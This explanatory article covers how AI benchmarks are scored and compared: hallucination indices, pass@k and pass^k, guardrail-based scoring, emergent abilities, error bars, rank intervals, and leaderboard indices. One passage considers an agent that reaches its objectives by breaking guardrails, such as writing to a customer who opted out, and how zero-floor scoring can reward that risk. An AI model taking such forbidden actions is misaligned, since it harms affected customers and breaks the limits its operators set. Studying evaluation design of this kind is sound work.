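The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Model A scores 5 and Model B scores 30. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It is 90% (45 of 50) for Model A and 25% (14 of 56) for Model B.

When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong and had an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but made far fewer errors, and it ranked first with an index of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but consider it unlikely to matter, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

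Rankings by accuracy and by the index still differed in results from 2026. In one set published by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57% but came third on the index with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. In later results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The 12-point difference is the percentage of questions it got wrong. Although it made few errors, its hallucination rate is about 57%, because wrong answers make up that share of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

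The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, corrected others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The current Intelligence Index counts accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. Out of 15 points, Model A would get 5.0 + 0.5 = 5.5 and Model B would get 4.4 + 3.75 = 8.15.

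Reporting the components separately shows whether a model's score improved through greater knowledge or less guessing. But it doesn't set a fixed threshold for answering, because the effect of one more answer on the hallucination rate depends on the model's other results. Model B would gain by replacing an abstention with an answer that had at least a 54% chance of being right, while Model A would need a chance of about 92%.

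At high accuracy, this rule can lower a model's score for a right answer. A model with 79 right answers, 12 errors and 9 abstentions, close to Claude Fable 5.2's results, would get 10.04 points. If it answered one of the nine correctly instead of abstaining, its 12 errors would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its total would fall to 10.00. The effect is tiny, but it wouldn't occur with a score based on right answers minus errors.

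### One attempt or several

When a benchmark runs each task several times, the usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If c out of n attempts succeed, the estimate is c/n. Artificial Analysis uses pass@1 for most of its tests.

Two other measures cover groups of k attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Chen and colleagues gave the standard estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and the designers of tau-bench introduced pass^k in 2024:

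pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k attempts that can be chosen from n. The estimators count how many of these groups contain at least one success, or only successes.

Model A succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts on the first coding task. Five attempts form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs. Three pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Only one pair contains both successes, so pass^2 is 1/10 = 0.1. A simpler method treats the success rate of 0.4 as exact, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for pass@2 and 0.4² = 0.16 for pass^2, but such estimates are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k.

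A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. Model A had the same result on both coding tasks, while Model B succeeded four times on one and never on the other:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| pass@2 | **0.7** | 0.5 |
| pass^2 | 0.1 | **0.3** |

The two models tie on a single attempt. Model A is better if someone can make two attempts and keep the one that works, and Model B is better if both attempts have to work.

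Pass@k suits work in which a reliable check can pick out a success, such as a program with good tests or a proof that a computer can verify. Without such a check, a user with ten answers doesn't know which one is right, so a high pass@10 is of little use. Pass@k also rises with k for any model that succeeds occasionally, so one model's pass@10 isn't comparable with another's pass@1.

Pass^k suits work that a model has to do repeatedly without supervision, such as processing refunds. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance that five in a row succeed is only 59%. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for its data analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent. It runs each of the 80 tasks five times and counts a task only if the model gets it right every time.

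### Partial credit, all-pass scores and guardrails

A task with several requirements can also be scored with partial credit or under an all-pass rule, which gives credit only for meeting every criterion. In the opening table, Model A met nine of ten criteria on both reports, while Model B met all ten on one and six on the other. Model A scores higher with partial credit (90% to 80%), but Model B scores higher under the all-pass rule (50% to 0%).

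GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, has two scores. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 tasks five times, and the main score is the share of the 500 attempts that met every criterion. The secondary score is the average share of criteria met. The main score is demanding because the tasks have nearly 13 criteria on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would pass the whole task only 51% of the time.

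An all-pass score makes sense if a single fault makes the work unusable, as a wrong figure in a contract might. Partial credit is better for detecting progress on tasks that no model can yet complete, but it can give unusable work a high score. A partial-credit score also depends on how the designers divided the task. If they split an easy requirement into five criteria, a model gets five times the credit for it, unless they adjust the weights.

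Partial credit alone can also hide harm. Suppose a model has to send renewal notices to ten customers without contacting anyone who has opted out. If it sends all ten but also writes to a customer who opted out, it would still get full credit for the notices. AutomationBench-AA, the test with simulated office software, separates objectives, which the model has to achieve, from guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. The score for a task is the percentage of objectives achieved, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to legal work in Harvey LAB-AA, where one material hallucination cancels the credit for a task.

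A rule that gives a score of zero for any guardrail violation removes the reward for reaching the objectives by forbidden means. However, a score can't fall below zero, so a model that does nothing gets the same score as one that does damage, just as accuracy gives abstentions and errors the same score. The rule may also reward risks that an employer wouldn't accept. If a model has achieved 40% of the objectives and can achieve the rest only by an action that may break a guardrail, stopping gives a score of 40%. Continuing has a higher expected score as long as the chance of a violation is below 60%. A negative score for violations would lower that 60% threshold.

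### All-or-nothing scores and sudden improvement

The choice of scoring rule also affects how progress looks over time. In 2022, several researchers reported "emergent abilities", where scores on a task stayed close to zero for small models and then rose suddenly beyond a certain model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps resulted from the choice of metric.

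Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match grader accepts the answer only if all ten are right, which has a probability of p¹⁰:

| Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column improves steadily, but the second barely changes before rising steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this effect on multiplication and addition problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they replaced accuracy with a measure of how many tokens were wrong in an answer, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Small models also had an accuracy above zero when the test had enough questions to detect it. In the large BIG-bench collection, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a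 multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

Jason Wei, who had led one of the 2022 papers on emergence, replied that exact match is often the measure people care about. A calculator that gets only most digits right is useless, so for users the ability to get whole answers right may really arrive suddenly, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, but it limits the conclusions researchers can draw from it. A smoother metric helps them anticipate progress, though exact match may still show when the model becomes useful.

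In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of by size. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics such as the Brier score. So all-or-nothing scoring explains some sudden jumps, but probably not all of them.

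A continuous metric doesn't guarantee good forecasts of accuracy. In a 2024 follow-up on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the right option isn't enough to predict accuracy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. With four options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the others have 0.2 each, but wrong if one has 0.5.

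## How much of a score difference is chance

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of three percentage points is about six questions. A tester has to work out how often chance alone would produce a gap that size before drawing any conclusion from it.

### Item variation and run variation

Chance affects a score in two ways. Item variation comes from the choice of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a model might have scored a few points higher or lower on a different 198 of the same kind. Run variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

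Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar ones. The true score is what the model would average over the whole pool. If x is the model's chance of getting a given question right, and it answers each of n questions K times, then

variance of the score = (variance of x + average of x(1 − x) ÷ K) ÷ n

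Let x be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The variance of x across questions is item variation, and the average of x(1 − x) is run variation. Averaging K answers per question divides run variation by K but doesn't change item variation. If the values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 1, item variation is 1/12 and run variation is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

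Setting the temperature to zero removes run variation but can increase item variation by the same amount. On true-or-false questions, a model that had a 60% chance of being right would then always be right, and one with a 40% chance would always be wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the item variation, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run variation dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item variation at 0.2, with similar totals. Where a test needs no written working, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score, which removes run variation.

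Item variation doesn't matter if the test is only meant to measure performance on those particular questions. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

### Standard errors for GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true score. For a single run with right-or-wrong marks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

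where p is the accuracy. For a model that scores 77% on GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or about 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 71% to 83%. That is wider than the 74% to 80% spread that Epoch AI found across prompts and temperatures. Testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, according to Epoch AI, which removes most of the run variation but none of the item variation.

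Agentic tests tend to be smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. For a model that scores 50%, with chances of success spread evenly as in Miller's example, the standard error depends on the number of attempts as follows:

| Attempts per task | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | ±12.1 points |
| 3 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points |
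| Unlimited | 3.6 points | ±7.0 points |

The three repeats help, but the sample is still only 66 tasks. Counting the 198 attempts as 198 separate tasks would give a standard error of 3.6 points, which in this example is as low as unlimited repeats of the 66 tasks could bring it. Miller's method is to average the attempts on each task first, then calculate the standard error from the 66 averages. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench because its intervals cover only the variation between runs.

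### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks for two different questions in one group, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If marks within groups tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in several languages.

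| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test had ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

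When problems come in groups of m, the textbook formula multiplies the standard error for independent problems by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike results within a group are. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so with ten variants of each template the standard error is 2.8 times as large, and 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Results on SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04.

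Corrections calculated from the test itself are unreliable when the test has very few groups. A cluster bootstrap, for example, builds many simulated tests by drawing whole groups at random from the real one. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from a single repository, because every simulated test was then identical to the real one. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match.

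### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Some luck then cancels out, because a set of unusually hard questions lowers both scores. The paired standard error uses the difference between the two marks on each question:

paired SE = √(variance of (s_A − s_B) ÷ n)

Suppose two models get these results on GPQA Diamond:

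| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 129 | 24 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 35 |

Model A answers 153 of 198 questions correctly (77.3%) and model B answers 139 (70.2%), a gap of 7.1 points. If the tester ignores that both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the gap is √(3.0² + 3.3²), or about 4.4 points. The 95% interval then runs from −1.6 to 15.7, so B could well be the better model. If the tester instead pairs the answers by question, the difference between A and B is +1 on 24 questions, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest. The variance of these differences is 34/198 − 0.071², or about 0.167. This gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from 1.4 to 12.8, which is entirely above zero and so favours A.

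A simpler check uses only the 34 questions on which the models differ. If they were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about 2.4% of the time.

In the example, the paired standard error is close to the 3.0 points for A alone. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, found this pattern on many benchmarks, and offers it as a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. In these paired comparisons, run variation was usually larger than item variation because models of similar ability tend to fail the same questions. Averaging several runs therefore helps more when comparing models than when scoring one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing,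 and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

### How many questions a test needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true gap δ between two models. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ²

ω² is the item variation in the difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are their run variations, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With no run variation and an ω² of 1/9, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. (Miller derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, and so 727 questions.) With a run variation of 1/6 for each model and one answer per question, the number rises from 969 to about 3,900.

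Few current benchmarks are that large. With 198 questions and the same assumptions, the smallest gap a tester could reliably detect is about 13 points with one run and 7.5 with ten. With 66 tasks and three runs, it is about 16 points. Wang's rule of thumb gives a smaller figure of about 10 points for a single run of 198 questions, but this is still far more than the usual gap between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

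### Intervals for small tests

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends above 100%.

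Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and checked how often each kind of interval contained them. At 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals succeeded 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The ordinary bootstrap was unreliable too. Two alternatives worked well. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

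The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every true accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%. The choice of method matters much less for GPQA Diamond, where a score of 77% gives a Wilson interval of 70.7% to 82.3% and the usual formula gives 71.1% to 82.9%.

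Bayesian versions also did best in simulations of paired models and grouped questions. Those simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they used the same kind of statistical model. However, the method generally performed at least as well as the usual formula even when its assumed starting distribution was wrong.

### Why the top score is probably too high

Ranking models by score favours lucky models as well as able ones. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 77% on GPQA Diamond and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would average about 81.6%. In practice, the models answer the same questions, so their chance errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller.

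Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard overstates its top score, using results for 173 entries from February 2026. They repeatedly drew a random sample of about 270 of the 500 tasks, ranked the entries on that sample, and compared the winner's score on it with the same entry's score on the full test. Their estimate is the average excess, scaled to the size of the full test. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%.

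The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than that 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To test the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average overstatement from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for variation across tasks, so luck in a single run could inflate a winning score further.

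### Intervals for ranks

The same resampling shows how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Each leader's 80% interval ran from first to sixth place. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the top tier because each entry's interval includes sixth place.

Another way to build such intervals is to test every pair of models. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) counts how many other models are significantly better than a given model and how many are significantly worse. If two of nine other models are significantly better and five are significantly worse, the model ranks between third and fifth. Running so many tests would produce some false alarms, so the paper applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

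The width of the interval depends on what the tester treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used MMLU results for 15 models with 100 prompts. The ranking looked certain when they treated every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample made little difference, so the choice of subjects mattered more than the wording of the prompts.

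Ordinary bootstrap intervals for ranks can be badly wrong when models are equally good. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that, in simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks in each resample than the full test contains to reduce this problem. An interval's coverage guarantee also normally applies only when people check the results once, after testing ends. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid when people check a leaderboard repeatedly during testing.

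### How often testers report uncertainty

In 2024, Miller found that results on question-and-answer benchmarks largely lacked error bars, with Meta's Llama 3 report a notable exception. In 2026, Neuhof and Benjamini still described rankings without any measure of uncertainty as typical. Readers often lack the data to calculate it themselves, because a paired comparison needs each model's result on every item. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined papers on diagnosing faults in microservices, software made of many small connected programs. None of the 21 papers whose data could be checked had released those results for every method and dataset in its main comparison, though this was a convenience sample from a narrow field. SWE-bench does publish results for each task, which is why Wang, Qiu, and Xu and colleagues could all analyse it.

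### Choosing benchmarks that separate models

Developers face a related problem during training. They compare small models to choose, for example, between two sets of training data, and hope that the better choice will also be better for a large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looked for benchmarks that support such decisions. They defined

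signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints ÷ their average

If models score from 30% to 42% with an average of 36%, the signal is the 12-point range divided by the average, or 0.33. Suppose the last checkpoints of a typical model (copies saved partway through training) also average 36%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The noise is then 0.6 divided by 36, or 0.017, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

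Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different datasets and checked how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well, but the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

A larger test wasn't always better. The 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios had a higher combined ratio than all 57 subjects, and using only those 16 raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6 points. Many of the subjects with poor ratios also contained faulty questions. This doesn't refute Miller's case for more questions, because the ratio's measure of noise covers only changes during training. It leaves out item variation, which increases when a test is cut to 16 subjects.

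Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also helped. The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and the share of correct decisions rose from 68% to 95%. Bits per byte can distinguish between small models that rarely solve these tasks, but it can't rank commercial models whose log-probabilities aren't available.

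## How leaderboards combine scores into an index or ranking

A table of benchmark results rarely has one clear winner. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, six models each ranked first on at least one of the nine tests. To rank models overall, a leaderboard needs a rule for how much a lead on one test counts against a deficit on another. It can average the scores, count how often each model beats the others, or estimate an underlying ability that would explain the scores.

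### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index give a quarter of the total to each of four categories:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for simulated business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office tasks in simulated software | 5% |
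| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions or abstains | 15% |
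| | HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult expert questions | 10% |

Models can use tools or run code on six of these tests, which carry 70% of the weight, so the index mostly ranks models on work with tools.

Eight of the tests produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

converted score = clamp((Elo − 500) ÷ 2000)

The clamp function replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1, so a rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2500 or more scores 1. At the launch of version 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with a rating of 1812. Its converted score is (1812 − 500) ÷ 2000 = 0.656, which adds 0.656 × 15 = 9.84 points to its index. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is fixed at 1000, gets 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points.

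The formula that converts Elo ratings into scores also affects how much they count towards the index. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points, the same as a lead of five percentage points on FrontierCode. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1500 instead of 2000, the same Elo lead would add one point, although the table would still show a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so later comparisons don't change its score.

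Small changes to the weights can decide a close ranking. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Claude led FrontierCode by 46% to 42%, and GPT-6 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science by 63% to 59%. With equal weights, these gaps cancel out. If Artificial Analysis moved FrontierCode's 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude would lose 1.2 points relative to GPT-6 Astra, which could reverse the order. Someone who needs a model for scientific work might well prefer those weights, and no statistical test can show which set of weights is right.

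### Ten months of revisions

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in January 2026, combined ten tests: GDPval-AA, τ²-Bench Telecom, Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode, AA-LCR, AA-Omniscience, IFBench, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt. By October, Artificial Analysis had removed or revised all of them. It had also given more weight to tests with secret questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on.

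| Version | Added or upgraded | Removed without a direct replacement | Weight of tests with secret questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June) | New versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench | IFBench | 20% |
| 4.2 (September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 (September) | AutomationBench-AA in place of τ-Bench, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | None | 45% |
| 5.0 (October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, new versions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 60% |

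Some weights changed a lot. GDPval-AA carried 20% of the index in June, 10% in September and nothing by the end of October.

Revising an index can change the gaps between models' scores without changing the models' order. The next table compares scores from the end of May, taken from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), with the version 4.1 scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published two weeks later.

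| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 61 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 11 |

Claude's lead over Gemini grew from 4 points to 10 because version 4.1 used harder agentic tasks, where a model works in many steps with tools, and gave them more weight.

Other revisions did change the order. Aigazine, a news site, reported 73 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5 under version 3.0. Under version 4.0, Claude led by 49 to 48. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, but behind it in version 5. New models also change the rankings. Google rose from seventh to third among developers between versions 4.2 and 5, largely because it had released Gemini 4 Argon.

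The choice of tests can greatly change the gap between closed and open models. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which was 11 points fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Its developer had announced but not yet released the weights. Two tests introduced in version 5, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for about 7 of those 11 points, although they carry only a quarter of the index's weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

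Version 5 also widened the gaps between scores. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort doubled from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 20 to 29. A 12-point gap in version 5 therefore represents less than four times the practical difference of a 3-point gap in version 4.3. Because scores from different versions can't be joined into one trend, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time.

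### Mean win rate

A leaderboard can avoid converting scores to a common scale by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. Stanford's HELM did this with the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over all the benchmarks. Averaging the raw scores would mean little, because HELM measured some tasks by accuracy and others by how much a summary's wording overlapped with a reference.

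The method discards the size of each lead, so winning by a tenth of a point counts as much as winning by 40 points. The result also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. The following invented scores for two strong models, A and B, and a weak one, C, show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 72 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 69 | 35 |
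| 4 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 5 | 48 | 58 | 52 |

If the leaderboard contains only A and B, A wins three of the five tasks, so its mean win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Now someone adds C. On tasks 1 to 3, A beats both B and C, and B beats only C. On tasks 4 and 5, B beats both A and C, and A beats neither.

| | Only A and B | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| A | **60%** | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 60% |
| B | 40% | (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = **70%** |
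| C | | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 20% |

B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed and C is far behind both. A developer could exploit this by submitting weak models that happen to beat a rival on a few tasks.

An average score doesn't have this problem. B averages 67.4 and A averages 64.6, with or without C. But averages depend on the scale of each task. Marking tasks 4 and 5 out of 25 instead of 100 would divide every score on them by four. A would then lead B by a total of 249.5 to 248.5, although the order on every task would be the same. HELM's Capabilities leaderboard, launched in 2025, uses the mean score instead of the mean win rate.

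### Benchmarks as elections

Economists have studied the same difficulty in voting, where the aim is to turn many people's rankings of candidates into one. In a benchmark, the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no method that combines rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking from any set of votes.
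- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.
- No single voter decides every result.

The mean win rate fails the third condition, as the example showed. Ranking one model above another when it wins on a majority of tasks would meet the condition, but it might not produce a consistent ranking, because A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

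In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how often this happens in practice, which Arrow's theorem does not establish. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each benchmark, they calculated diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs between tasks, and sensitivity to changes that should be irrelevant. Examples of such changes are adding weaker models to a ranking-based benchmark and rescaling a task's scores without changing the order on that task.

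Zhang and Hardt found that the overall rankings of existing multi-task benchmarks were highly unstable when a model was added or a task's scores were rescaled, and that more diverse benchmarks were less stable. If all tasks put the models in the same order, neither change can reverse the order of two models, but a single task would give the same ranking. Tasks that disagree provide more information about the models, but they also make the overall ranking depend on how the scores are combined. A designer therefore can't remove the instability by adding a wider range of tasks, which is the usual remedy for a narrow benchmark. Publishing the separate task scores at least lets readers see where the tasks disagree.

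### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages and win rates both work best when every model has a score on every benchmark. In practice, testers run old models on old benchmarks and new models on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Their solution became the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical approach from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as the basis of the index. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

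performance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (machine learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected scores are

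WeirdML: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.69) = 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.38) = 72%

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more precisely than WeirdML does, but a model 20 points above that level would score close to 100%. WeirdML separates models across a wider range of capability.

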